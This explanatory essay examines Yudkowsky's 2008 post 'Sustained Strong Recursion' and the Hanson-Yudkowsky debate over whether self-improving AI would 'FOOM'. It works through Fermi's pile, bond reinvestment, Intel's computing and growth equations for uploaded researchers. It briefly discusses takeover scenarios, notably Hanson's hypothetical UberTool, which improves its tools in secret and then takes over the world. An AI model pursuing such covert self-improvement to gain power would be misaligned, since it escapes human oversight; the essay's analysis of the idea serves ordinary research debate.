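# Sustained Strong Recursion: Yudkowsky's 2008 Argument about Self-Improvement

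## The 2008 debate and the idea of a critical threshold

"Sustained Strong Recursion" is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published on 5 December 2008. It is about what happens to a growth curve when a process's output feeds back into its speed. Yudkowsky called this recursion, and wanted to distinguish loops that keep raising their own rate from loops that give only one boost or a very faint one. He wrote the post during a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, that ran through November and December on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) later reprinted the whole exchange. Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, it would become far smarter than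 anything else and could then make technical advances that would take humans decades. This is also called hard takeoff.

Yudkowsky thought that most critics objected to the speed, and that Hanson objected instead to the idea that one project could do this alone, ahead of the wider economy. But in his own summary, from 30 November, Hanson found it hardest to accept a growth rate (he mentioned doubling in an hour) so far out of proportion to every earlier one. The two objections amount to one, since a single project can leave everybody else behind only if it grows faster than they can react. On 5 December, more than three weeks into the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) began *Sustained Strong Recursion* with what he called a "sticking point" over the word recursion. The post is about bonds, Intel's engineers and researchers who run as software, and it mentions nuclear chain reactions only in passing.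 But it relies on an idea from his posts of the preceding fortnight, that a self-improving process has a critical threshold.

### The question from 1996

The quarrel had begun in November 1996, when Hanson suggested on a transhumanist mailing list that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each further step. In reply, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, assumed that computer power doubles every two years. If the researchers are themselves computers, he argued, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling then takes two years by the clock, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computer power reaches infinity after four years. Hanson (1996) replied the next day, under the same title, that computer power is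 not the same thing as smartness and that the step to subjective years needed an argument.

A day later Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced an essay based on the same idea. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduced the opening, where Yudkowsky supposes that speeds double every two years and asks "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" When Yudkowsky quoted the question in 2008, he gave the doubling period as eighteen months and said the question now sounded "horrifyingly naive" to him. He kept it because it illustrated his continuing belief that the future contains a feedback loop that the past lacks, which makes past trends a poor guide to the future.

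### Fermi's pile

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) found a better illustration in the story of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built as a pile of graphite and uranium layers in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and others split more uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. A pile is subcritical if k is below 1 and critical if k is 1 or more. Fermi calculated that his pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57.

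On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team drew out the last control rod a little at a time. After each pull, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the first pull, Fermi correctly predicted the spot on the graph where this would happen. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would keep climbing, which it did. The pile had a k of 1.0006, and Fermi let it run for twenty-eight minutes while the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

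Both behaviours come out of one sum. If k is below 1, a single fission leads on average to k more, then k² more, and so on, and the expected total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

At k = 0.9994, a chain produces about 1,667 fissions and then ends, so a steady trickle of stray neutrons supports a steady level of radiation and the trace goes flat. At k = 1.0006, the total has no limit. Each generation of fissions is 0.06% larger than the one before, so the rate doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155, generations. Each doubling took two minutes, so a generation lasted roughly a tenth of a second on average, counting the neutrons that decaying byproducts release late. In 28 minutes the intensity doubled fourteen times, growing about 16,000-fold. If a pile with k = 0.9994 had started at the same intensity and then been cut off from stray neutrons, its intensity would have fallen about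 16,000-fold in the same time, though nobody could have told the two piles apart over any one generation.

Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong, even though the underlying physics does not change abruptly. In his analogy, improvements take the place of fissions, and k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. He admitted that the analogy is loose, because a pile repeats the same event, while a program cannot apply the same speed-up to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time. He therefore did not expect a smooth exponential at a calculable rate, but he thought an observer taking a broad view might still ask what the average factor was.

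The analogy has two larger gaps. First, Fermi could use theory to predict which layer would make the pile critical, while commenters on the post pointed out that Yudkowsky had no model for calculating a comparable number. Second, a process above the threshold can still be slow. If a generation of improvements took a month instead of a tenth of a second, a k of 1.0006 would mean one doubling every 96 years. For a FOOM, k has to be well above 1 or the cycle has to be very short.

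### Three loops that died out

The day after the Fermi post, Yudkowsky went through some real or nearly real cases of self-improvement and judged k to be below 1 in each.

His simplest was the optimizing compiler. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and an optimizing one makes the resulting code run faster. A programmer can write such a compiler in its own language and then run it on itself. What comes out is the same compiler, only quicker, and a second pass normally changes nothing, because the logic that picks the optimizations is the same as before. Yudkowsky allowed one exception. Imagine a compiler with so many possible optimizations to search through that it always runs out of time. A faster version of it gets through more of the search and so finds more. Say the first pass yields a 20% gain, and say (unrealistically, as he noted) that the gain is proportional to the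 amount of searching. The second compiler does 1.2 times as much searching and gains 24%. The third does 1.24 times as much and gains 24.8%. The speeds approach

1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25,

and the compiler stops at a 25% improvement. This is the subcritical pile again, with k = 0.2.

EURISKO, a program written by Douglas Lenat, is a more interesting failure. In the 1980s it worked on problems from circuit design to the war game Traveller, where it became champion without having played a human before. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb for searching, and some of these invented and revised heuristics, including themselves. For example, it started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. Lenat spent most of his effort finding a way to write the rules so that they could alter themselves without usually breaking.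 Yudkowsky considered this a more tightly closed loop than anything before it, including human thought and natural selection. Yet each self-modification led to too few new ones, and EURISKO stopped making progress despite having full access to its own rules, even with Lenat pruning the heuristics by hand.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why EURISKO stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge about the structure of a problem that makes a whole range of solutions easy to find, as calculus did for physics. Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had come to think that AI researchers overrated architecture and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat went on to the Cyc project, which set out to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. If Lenat was right, redesigning a mind's architecture would bring less than Yudkowsky hoped,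 and a FOOM that depended on it would be less plausible. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge, just English words attached to symbols, and that anyone could check this by replacing the words with random labels and seeing what the program could still do. Hanson replied that a person whose every word turned into a random label could not hold a conversation either. EURISKO's history is compatible with both accounts, since the program was short of both insight and knowledge.

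The third case came from Hanson, who had opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. It would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge when it was strong enough to "take over the world". The next day he named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying something like this. Engelbart argued in 1962 that computers could become a set of tools for making better tools, and he led a team that spent years on the idea. In 1968 they showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought that even a glimpse of modern software would not have saved the project, because useful tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which build up across a large community of makers and users.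 He asked why a small group of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky replied that the loop had been too weak. A computer might make its user 10% better at certain problems, including some to do with computers, but people still had to do most of the work, and a mouse does not design a better mouse. He thought the outcome would have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10% was far too low for an office worker with modern equipment. Yudkowsky said that he was counting only the part of the gain that goes back into making better tools, which excluded office work. But he had no measurement to support the figure, and much depends on it. Engelbart's failure cannot settle the disagreement either, because the designers in his laboratory were human throughout. Hanson could read it as evidence about small teams, while Yudkowsky could read it as evidence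 about loops that run through people who are not themselves improved.

### Tools and minds

On 1 December Yudkowsky described what an AI would have that Engelbart's team had lacked. He sorted the causes behind any solved problem into five levels. When someone designs a bridge, for example, the bridge is the object level. The knowledge level is what the designer knows, such as how gravity works, and the metaknowledge level is knowledge of how to find things out, especially science and mathematics. The cognitive level is the neural circuitry that does the thinking, and the metacognitive level is whatever built that circuitry, which for humans was natural selection.

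People have added enormously to their knowledge and metaknowledge, and these additions reinforce one another. But on Yudkowsky's account, the brain's circuitry has stayed roughly constant for ten thousand years, and nothing an engineer learns from building a bridge changes the design of the engineer's brain. Suppose an AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. It can treat this as an ordinary object-level problem, like writing a chess program. But if its own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and approach the next problem with a better mind, which merges the top and bottom levels. Yudkowsky distinguished this from inventing agriculture and using the surplus to feed more inventors.

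He then made a much bolder claim, that once the loop closes, progress should either flatline, as it did with the compiler and EURISKO, or blow up. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He based this on history. Natural selection, working at a constant rate, did not take longer and longer over each step towards the human brain, and a roughly constant brain then produced technology at an exponential pace. One reader objected that research confined to a single field usually brings only logarithmic returns, so an AI studying nothing but itself would slow down. Yudkowsky had already conceded a version of this as a "small conceivable" loophole, that intelligent search might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. The loophole looks bigger than that, because the middle ground is narrow only if k stays constant. If k starts above 1 and falls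 as the easy improvements get used up, growth can take off and then level out at almost any height, which can't be predicted from the existence of a threshold.

Hanson challenged the distinction. In late November he wrote that many important innovations had given people deliberate control over something they could not usefully change before, and that each one made it easier to improve everything else. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked why these earlier changes were not also "recursive", and why the word should be reserved for changes to mental architecture. In a comment on the 1 December post, he added that almost anything new can be described as unprecedented or as another instance of something familiar, and that the question is which description is more useful. Yudkowsky answered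 that anyone using a description too coarse to include the new loop will simply extend the old trend, like someone extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

Yudkowsky's distinction was reasonable, but it didn't answer Hanson's question. Farming and industry also fed back into the rate of progress, so the case for treating an AI differently must rest on how strongly its improvements would feed back, which a list of levels can't show. Four days later, he proposed testing this by changing what a process has accumulated so far and seeing how much its rate of progress changes.

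## What counts as sustained and strong: the bond and the Intel test

Yudkowsky introduces the test in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The narrator urges him to invest and praises compound interest. The friend keeps proposing schemes that he thinks should qualify, but most of them fall short.

### The friend's bonds

He first buys a ten-year bond for $10,000. It pays $500 a year, and he plans to roll it over whenever it matures. He thinks this must be recursion, since he has used his earnings to raise his rate of earning. But his income rises from $100,000 a year to $100,500 and stays there. His total earnings after t years are 100,500t instead of 100,000t, a very slightly steeper straight line. The money fed back once and then stopped, so the recursion isn't sustained. Yudkowsky puts the self-optimizing compiler in the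 same class.

The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. At the same 5% interest, each bond adds $5 to his yearly income, so after twenty years he earns an extra $100 a year. The purchase repeats, but its size doesn't depend on how much he has earned. If he unexpectedly found $10,000, he would still buy only his $100 bond, and the windfall would make no difference to his later income. If he instead invested half of any money he found, he would put $5,000 into bonds and earn another $250 a year.

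Yudkowsky uses the windfall as his test in the rest of the post. He asks whether increasing the accumulated total from outside raises the rate of earning.

If the friend invests 0.1% of everything he earns, coupons included, the loop barely passes. He would put $10 of a $10,000 windfall into bonds, which at 5% interest would bring in 50 cents a year. At that rate, his income would take nearly 14,000 years to double. Yudkowsky calls this loop sustained but extremely weak, and says that any stronger one would easily outrun it.

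The friend next proposes to start with a single dollar and reinvest everything it earns. The narrator objects that transaction costs would use up the dollar. Even without those costs, a dollar growing at 5% a year would take about 236 years to reach $100,000, so a loop that reinvests everything can still start too small to matter.

Finally he proposes to hold $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvest 80% of the coupons. His holdings, y, then grow by 0.8 × 5% = 4% a year:

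dy/dt = 0.04y, so y = $100,000 · e^(0.04t).

Here dy/dt is the rate at which y changes. The holdings double in a little over seventeen years and keep doubling. The scheme meets both conditions because the new bonds pay coupons that buy more bonds, and an extra $10,000 of bonds would raise his income by $500 in the first year and by more each year after that.

Yudkowsky's general formula for adding recursion replaces y = F(t), where the total depends on elapsed time, with dy/dt = F(y), where the rate of growth depends on the total so far. For example, someone who earns money at a steady rate has y = At, a straight line. Adding recursion changes this to dy/dt = Ay, which gives exponential growth.

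Rewriting the first equation as the second requires new information. A is the friend's salary in the first equation, $100,000 a year, but has to be a percentage growth rate in the second. The 4% comes from the interest rate and the friend's habits, neither of which is in his old earnings curve. Yudkowsky also changes the meaning of y from total earnings to the value of the bonds. So the formula describes a kind of change, in which growth comes to depend on what has already accumulated, but the strength of that dependence still has to be found separately.

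### Intel with the wrong computers

Yudkowsky then applied the test to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He took the interval to be eighteen months and used the name loosely for the whole family of exponential trends in computing. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, served as what Yudkowsky openly called his strawman, arguing that chip engineers use computers and that Moore's law is therefore already recursive. (Tyler replied that he had not said those words, but that he would happily defend something like them.)

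Suppose that Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, or that they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use but not learn from. Yudkowsky guessed that either change would make little difference, moving the doubling time from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen or nineteen. At one doubling every eighteen months, computers become about a hundred times more powerful in ten years, so his guess implies that each doubling of the engineers' computing power would speed up their progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that Intel probably spent far less on computers than on salaries and factories, so computing power was not what held it back. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited correction from anyone who had.

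A commenter called Jed responded to the invitation. He had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, where he ran an AI lab. He thought that progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. For example, the slowest chains of circuitry on a chip limit its speed, and engineers find them by simulating the chip's physics. A better simulation lets them leave a smaller safety margin, and the quality of the simulation was usually limited by the available computing power. Jed also described a colleague who had worked out how to watch the charges in a working chip with a scanning electron microscope. The technique required a lot of custom software, and it revealed the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose.

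Jed then estimated that with computers from ten years ahead, Intel could go through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. With computers from ten years back, new designs would appear much more slowly and would have to be very conservative. But designing a chip is separate from developing the manufacturing process, which determines how small the transistors can be and so how many will fit. Process development needs a lot of physical experiment, which faster computers would not speed up. Jed said that he had never been a process designer, and he assumed "very conservatively" that computing power had no effect on process development. On that assumption, the transistor count, which is what Moore's law is strictly about, would not grow any faster. Intel would get its extra performance from more radical designs on the same number of transistors. Jed's testimony is therefore good evidence against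 Yudkowsky's guess about chip design, but much weaker evidence about Moore's law.

Another problem with the guess is that it is symmetrical, with the doubling time changing by one month whether the machines get faster or slower. If computing takes up one month of the eighteen, machines a hundred times faster would save nearly all of that month and bring the doubling time down to seventeen months, as Yudkowsky said. But machines a hundred times slower would stretch that one month to a hundred, and the doubling would take almost ten years. To keep it at nineteen months, Intel would have to find a way around its slow machines. Yudkowsky told another commenter that the company would use clusters of them, and that the cost would still be an insignificant fraction of its income. Jed doubted this, because programs that run well on many processors are hard to write and even harder to change.

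Intel's slides from four months later bear on both claims. In *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design*, Nallapa, Austin and colleagues (2009) counted 65,000 servers devoted to chip design, 70% of the company's total. Each chip design needed more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. A company can spread that many separate jobs over many machines, so clusters were a more practical answer than Jed allowed. But if a 1998 server had a hundredth of the power, Intel would have needed about 6.5 million of them, which is hard to see as an insignificant expense.

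Tapeout, the final stage of chip design, gives some idea of the difference between gaining computing power and going without it. According to Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design*, a new computing system helped cut tapeout from 25 days for the company's first 65-nanometre chip to 10 days for its first 45-nanometre one. A saving of fifteen days in eighteen months is well within Yudkowsky's guess. But over the following generations, the demand on the system grew almost thirtyfold. If Intel had kept the same machines and its engineers had not cut corners, tapeout would have taken about ten months.

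Tyler thought that Yudkowsky's test measured the wrong thing, because it left the rest of the economy unchanged and so counted only the feedback inside Intel. He agreed that Intel's chips had only a minor direct effect on productivity there. But the chips also help the people who write the software Intel uses, the people who make its monitors and keyboards, and the people who put useful information on the internet. A fair test would take the newer computers away from all of them too, and would presumably show a stronger feedback loop.

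### Chip design in 2026

Computing power still limits chip design. In 2024 Intel's engineers were running more than 273 million batch jobs a week, some lasting several days, according to Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance & Throughput* (2024). NVIDIA wrote in 2026 that engineers spend years checking a design before it is manufactured, and that several of the programs they use depend heavily on the speed of individual processor cores. NVIDIA's new Vera processor ran two of these programs up to 1.5 times faster on selected tasks, and the company is using it to design its next processors.

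AI has sped up some stages far more than that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports an example from William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist. Moving the company's library of standard circuit components to a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers about ten months, and an AI system now does it overnight on a single graphics processor. That is roughly 300 times faster, but the time to design a whole chip has not fallen nearly as much. Dally said the main bottleneck is verification, which means checking that a design behaves correctly.

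OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, had gone from initial design to tapeout in nine months. It credited this partly to its own models and partly to engineers at OpenAI and its partner, Broadcom. In August, it added in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI had shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification and had improved the chip's arithmetic circuits. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs to test the chip, counted from when OpenAI began hiring the team and got about sixteen months, which they still considered extremely fast. Yudkowsky's test would require timing the same team again without the models. Nobody has done this, so it's impossible to say how much of the speed came from AI.

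### The argument over the word

Hanson had said in mid-November that he wasn't sure he understood what Yudkowsky meant by "recursivity", and he was still unsure after reading the post. In the comments he distinguished two possible definitions. "Recursive" could mean accelerating growth, in which case one would still have to show that a given scenario, such as sped-up researchers looking for further speed-ups, is recursive. Or it could mean a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, in which case one would still have to show that the loop accelerates. Hanson had pointed out before that some loops do not. The textbook model of economic growth contains one. Machines raise output, and part of the output goes into more machines, but each extra machine adds less than the last and old ones wear out, so growth from this source alone eventually stops. Hanson added that Yudkowsky's model was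 extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and offered his formula, which changes y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). He agreed that the result need not take off, and said growth could stall for a billion years if F was flat or bounded. He also said that with less than proportional returns the new process would be slower than the original, which is not always true. For example, y = √t becomes dy/dt = √y, which, starting from near zero, gives roughly y = t²/4 and soon overtakes √t. Whenever F is positive and rises with y, growth accelerates at least a little. Hanson's two definitions are therefore closer under the formula than Yudkowsky suggested, and most of the disagreement is about whether F keeps rising in a real case.

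Hanson's sharper objection was that if recursion means rewriting an equation, a process either has it or lacks it. He asked why Yudkowsky had then called Engelbart "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's recursion was neither strong nor sustained. In the bond story, Engelbart had bought bonds with a low coupon, and the interest did not buy many more. Hanson noticed that the discussion of Intel contained no differential equations either, and he thought Yudkowsky had gone back to asking whether growth in one thing helps another thing that helps the first.

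Yudkowsky then said that recursion describes how one version of a system differs from another, and is not "true or false of a given system". Intel could be either of two systems. In one, giving the engineers much more or much less computing power would "tremendously" speed up or slow down their progress. Moore's law might then be exponential mainly because computers drive their own improvement. In the other, the change would have only "small fractional effects", and the exponential growth would need a different explanation. Perhaps customers care about multiples of computing power, so Intel spends whatever it takes to reach the next multiple and no more.

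This was a better answer than the formula because it replaced an argument about a word with a question about cause and effect. The historical curve alone can't answer that question, because a steady doubling time could fit either a weak loop or a strong one. The loop could be weak, since engineers' computers improved about a hundredfold every decade and the doublings did not come any faster. But Jed observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which used up the extra computing power. On his account, the loop could be strong and the doubling time would still be steady. Swapping the computers would distinguish the two explanations. But the benefit of a single delivery from 2018 would fade as chip designs became complex enough to need it, so Jed thought it would be more direct to imagine Intel always having computers from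 ten years ahead.

Hanson still did not know where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one. He said a very simple model might define it, but he didn't see how to extend that definition to more realistic models. Yudkowsky did not supply a line, and the bond story has none, because the investor's growth is exponential however small the share he reinvests. A friend who reinvests 0.1% of his income and a friend who reinvests 80% of his coupons both get exponential growth, the first extremely slowly and the second fast enough to matter within a working life.

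That is because Yudkowsky told his readers to ignore inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, the friend must reinvest more than 60% of his coupons for his bonds to gain real value, since 60% of 5% is 3%. At 80% his holdings grow by about 1% a year in real terms, and at 40% they shrink by about 1%. Inflation therefore creates a threshold, like the one in Fermi's pile. Strength is a matter of degree, but there can be a minimum it has to reach when something steadily reduces the gains, as growing complexity does in chip design. Giving Intel's engineers better computers would measure how much the loop contributes, which corresponds to the interest the friend reinvests. It would not directly measure how quickly the work gets harder, which we would need to know to draw Hanson's line.

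A single push also doesn't show whether a loop is sustained. The compiler that always runs out of time to search would respond well to its first improvement, then gain far less from each later pass. Anyone who tested it only once would record a strong loop, and would have to repeat the test to see the gains shrink.

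## Researchers who run on their own chips: what the equations show

After arguing that faster computers would hardly help Intel's human engineers, Yudkowsky imagined in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that the engineers were uploads, human minds running as software on the chips their own factories make. Everyone else runs on these chips too, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. He also assumed that robotics keeps pace, so the uploads can sense and act as fast as they think, and that Moore's law has not yet reached any physical limit. Because a brain does many things in parallel, a mind runs faster on a new chip even if the chip has more processors rather than faster ones.

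### From calendar time to thinking time

Yudkowsky started from the ordinary world, where the speed of computers, s, grows exponentially with time:

s = R(t) = e^t.

Yudkowsky called R the research curve. Moore's law might be exponential in the number of orbits Mars has completed, or in the time researchers have spent thinking, experimenting and building. As long as brains run at a constant speed, these two quantities rise together, so measurements of past progress can't distinguish between the two readings. Yudkowsky preferred the second because we know that researchers' work causes chips to improve.

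Let y be the subjective time that the researchers have lived through. On the second reading, s = R(y) = e^y. Uploads on chips of speed s experience s years for every year on the clock, so dy/dt = s. Putting the two together gives

dy/dt = e^y.

To solve this, rewrite it as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrate both sides. The result is

y = −ln(C − t), with speed s = 1/(C − t),

where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, subjective time and computer speed both go to infinity. If speed starts at 1, then C is the time that computers in the ordinary world take to become e (about 2.7) times faster. With a doubling every eighteen months, that is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

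Yudkowsky also described the process in words, with a slower timetable than the equation's. The first doubling takes 18 months and the next takes 9. Continuing the series gives 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months. It is slower because the researchers stay at their old speed until a doubling is complete. In the equation, every small improvement speeds them up at once, so the first doubling takes 13 months and the second takes 6.5.

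The stepped version is the argument Yudkowsky had made in 1996, except that it uses eighteen months instead of two years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already used the same series in 1985, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research group Forethought.

### Why the infinity is a warning about the model

Yudkowsky did not think infinite computation in finite time was possible, since it would need physical laws of a different character from the ones we know. The infinity therefore means that at least one of the assumptions must fail before the 26 months are over. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this with physics, where a singularity in a model is useful because it shows where something the model leaves out must take over. The curve may still fit well for most of the 26 months.

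One second before the end, the uploads have lived through only about 39 subjective years, and their chips have doubled in speed 26 times. Neither figure is outlandish. But the uploads now think about 68 million times faster than at the start, and for the next doubling the factories must make and install a whole generation of chips in half a second. A robot arm that used to move at one metre per second would have to move at more than a fifth of the speed of light. So the assumption that robotics keeps pace would fail even if the chips still had room to improve.

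The same paper generalises this. It calls the time needed to go once round a feedback loop the generation time, and proves that if the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum, progress can't become infinite by any finite date, however large the gain from each trip. Suppose that six of the eighteen months go on manufacturing steps that nobody can hurry, while the other twelve shrink as the uploads speed up. The doublings then take 18 months, 12, 9, 7.5 and so on, so growth approaches an ordinary exponential with a six-month doubling time. After ten years, computers are about 65,000 times faster, compared with about 100 times under the ordinary Moore's law.

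The same calculation applies to Intel's human engineers, with different numbers. Yudkowsky guessed that faster computers could remove about one of their eighteen months, whereas he let the uploads speed up all eighteen. A later essay, *Why AI may not foom*, illustrates the limit with a programmer who spends 5% of the working day looking through code. A tool that made this instantaneous would speed up the work by only about 5%. Running the researchers on their own chips makes the loop much stronger, but how much stronger depends on how much of the work still takes a fixed time.

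### A stall and a push

Yudkowsky's formula, dy/dt = R(y), also works for research curves that are not exponential. He imagined that, with ordinary human researchers, chips would stop improving in 2020 and resume only after a breakthrough in 2030. R is then flat for ten years of research. The uploads still have to do those ten years of research, but at the speed they have already reached.

Eight doublings fit between 2008 and 2020, and they make the uploads 256 times faster. The uploads would reach the stall a little before the end of the 26 months. The stall would last ten subjective years, which an outside observer would see as about 14 days without progress. If the same stall came after a single doubling, the observer would see it last five years. A stall therefore matters much less if it comes late. If it never ended, the uploads would keep thinking 256 times faster than before but would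 not get any faster.

If hands and senses were the bottleneck, Yudkowsky would replace R with a curve for progress in sensors and manipulators and solve the equation again.

He then applied his test of pushing on a process from outside. If someone gave the uploads chips from six doublings ahead but no new knowledge, they would notice little except that the planets seemed to slow down in the sky. Measured in outside time, they would do everything 2⁶ = 64 times faster. Starting from the beginning, they would need nine subjective years to learn to make such chips themselves. If they received the chips at the start, those nine years would take about 51 days of outside time instead of more than 25 months. Yudkowsky had guessed that a slightly larger push would make little difference to Intel's human engineers.

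The stall shows why Yudkowsky needed both adjectives in his title. If outside chips arrived while R was flat, they would still make the uploads 64 times faster, so the recursion would be strong. But the extra speed would not lead to better chips until the breakthrough, so the recursion would not yet be sustained.

### What Yudkowsky did not claim

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He did not explain how a whole civilisation had moved onto computers. He noted that cheaper computing would also let the civilisation create more researchers, which the equation leaves out. He added that someone would be bound to tamper with the uploads to make them more intelligent, and that the uploads could then tamper with themselves.

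This last omission mattered most to him, because he was interested in better minds and the model contains only faster ones. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, and a chimpanzee, whose brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, can't do in four years what a human does in one. He thought number, speed, size and design each followed a different law.

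Four days earlier, Yudkowsky had written that he did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations of this kind. He expected the real path to include jumps, bottlenecks and sudden gains in computing power, all magnified by the feedback. He therefore made only a qualitative prediction, that a self-improving AI should either flatline or FOOM.

### Growth between a stall and an explosion

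That prediction is still a claim about equations, because it allows an outcome in between only if returns diminish in exactly the right way. Yudkowsky did not test the prediction on a family of research curves, but doing so is easy.

An exponential R is a strong assumption. In a post from the same week, Yudkowsky himself pointed out that the record of Moore's law would equally fit exponentially growing investment with diminishing returns. If research effort doubled every three years while chips doubled in speed every eighteen months, speed would grow as the square of the total effort so far. Other ratios give other powers. For a fixed number of uploads, the equation then becomes

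dy/dt = y^p,

where y is the research done so far and p describes how strongly it raises the speed of further research. If p is not 1 and y starts at 1, the solution is

y = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)).

At p = 1 it is e^t. The table gives some examples.

| p | Solution | Value at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 + t | 11 |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 36 |
| 0.9 | (1 + t/10)¹⁰ | 1,024 |
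| 1 | e^t | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/10)¹⁰ | infinite at t = 10 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite at t = 1 |

For every p between 0 and 1, progress keeps getting faster in absolute terms but never becomes infinite, and its percentage growth rate continually falls. This happens across the whole range, so it doesn't depend on p having an exact value. Only steady exponential growth requires that, with p exactly 1. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore wrong within this family of equations.

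All of these curves keep rising, even at p = −1, where each step makes the next one harder. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not guarantee that growth stops, but it can stop for other reasons. The opportunities may run out, as in dy/dt = y(1 − y/1000), where y rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at 1,000. The research curve may go flat, leaving the uploads thinking at a constant speed. Or each improvement may trigger less than one further improvement, as in the compiler with k = 0.2, so the total gain is limited.

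Yudkowsky's remark that sublinear returns make the folded process slower is wrong by a wide margin. The folded version of y = √t overtakes the original at t ≈ 2.5, and by t = 100 it has reached 2,500 while the original has reached 10. Yudkowsky also gave Hanson the example y = log t, which becomes dy/dt = log y when folded. Starting from y = 2 (it would shrink if it started below 1), the folded version reaches nearly 500 by t = 100, when log t is only 4.6.

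The exponent does not determine how fast growth looks to us, because t can be measured in days or decades. A process with p = 0.9 that starts by growing at 100% a day grows a million-fold in a month, which anyone watching would call a FOOM. A process with p = 1.1 that starts at 10% a year becomes infinite in theory after a century. But after twenty years it has grown about ninefold, compared with about sevenfold for a plain exponential, and a noisy record might not reveal the difference.

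Yudkowsky had offered a version of his claim that depends on these constants. He wrote that flatline or FOOM amounts to saying that an AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole", meaning that it will look to us either stuck or explosive. This version is more defensible, because a process could run at almost any speed and only a small part of that range would seem gradual to a human observer. But human researchers would build the AI, which is some reason to expect it to start near their pace.

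*Why AI may not foom* develops this objection by supposing that after 80 years of research an AI becomes as capable as all the world's AI researchers together. At first, the AI adds one year's worth of progress per year to the 80 it already embodies, an improvement of 1.25% a year. If its rate of progress rises in proportion to its quality, doubling that quality takes more than fifty years.

The essay and Yudkowsky's upload model use the same rule, dy/dt = R(y), with different research curves R. The essay measures quality in years of research, so R is a straight line and y grows as a slow exponential. Yudkowsky made R an exponential, so y reaches infinity in 26 months. The essay's fifty-year figure and Yudkowsky's 26 months depend equally heavily on the choice of R. The fifty-year figure also assumes fixed hardware, although according to the essay, twice as much hardware would double the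 AI's speed.

### Hanson's objections

Before Hanson called the model "extremely stark", he gave some of his reasons in the comments on an earlier post, which he and Yudkowsky reprinted. The simplest growth models combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think into a single total for labour. A model that varies only thinking speed assumes that the rest stays constant. Three days after the upload post, Hanson added that research labs such as Intel's trade speed against salary and experience, so a model in which only speed counts "misses an awful lot".

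Hanson preferred the approach of his 1998 paper, which used a standard model in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky read the paper and objected that its machine workers became cheaper over time but never faster than humans. He answered the complaint about labour by arguing that a lab with chips a hundred times faster can run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, run a hundred times as many, or choose any mixture. The lab will choose whatever gives the most progress, so it will gain at least as much as it would from speed alone.

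This is a good answer about thinking, but it doesn't cover factories, materials or experiments. If these can't keep up, a fixed six months in every eighteen is enough to stop the equations from reaching infinity. Hanson also expected rapid growth, guessing that an economy of machine workers might double every week to month.

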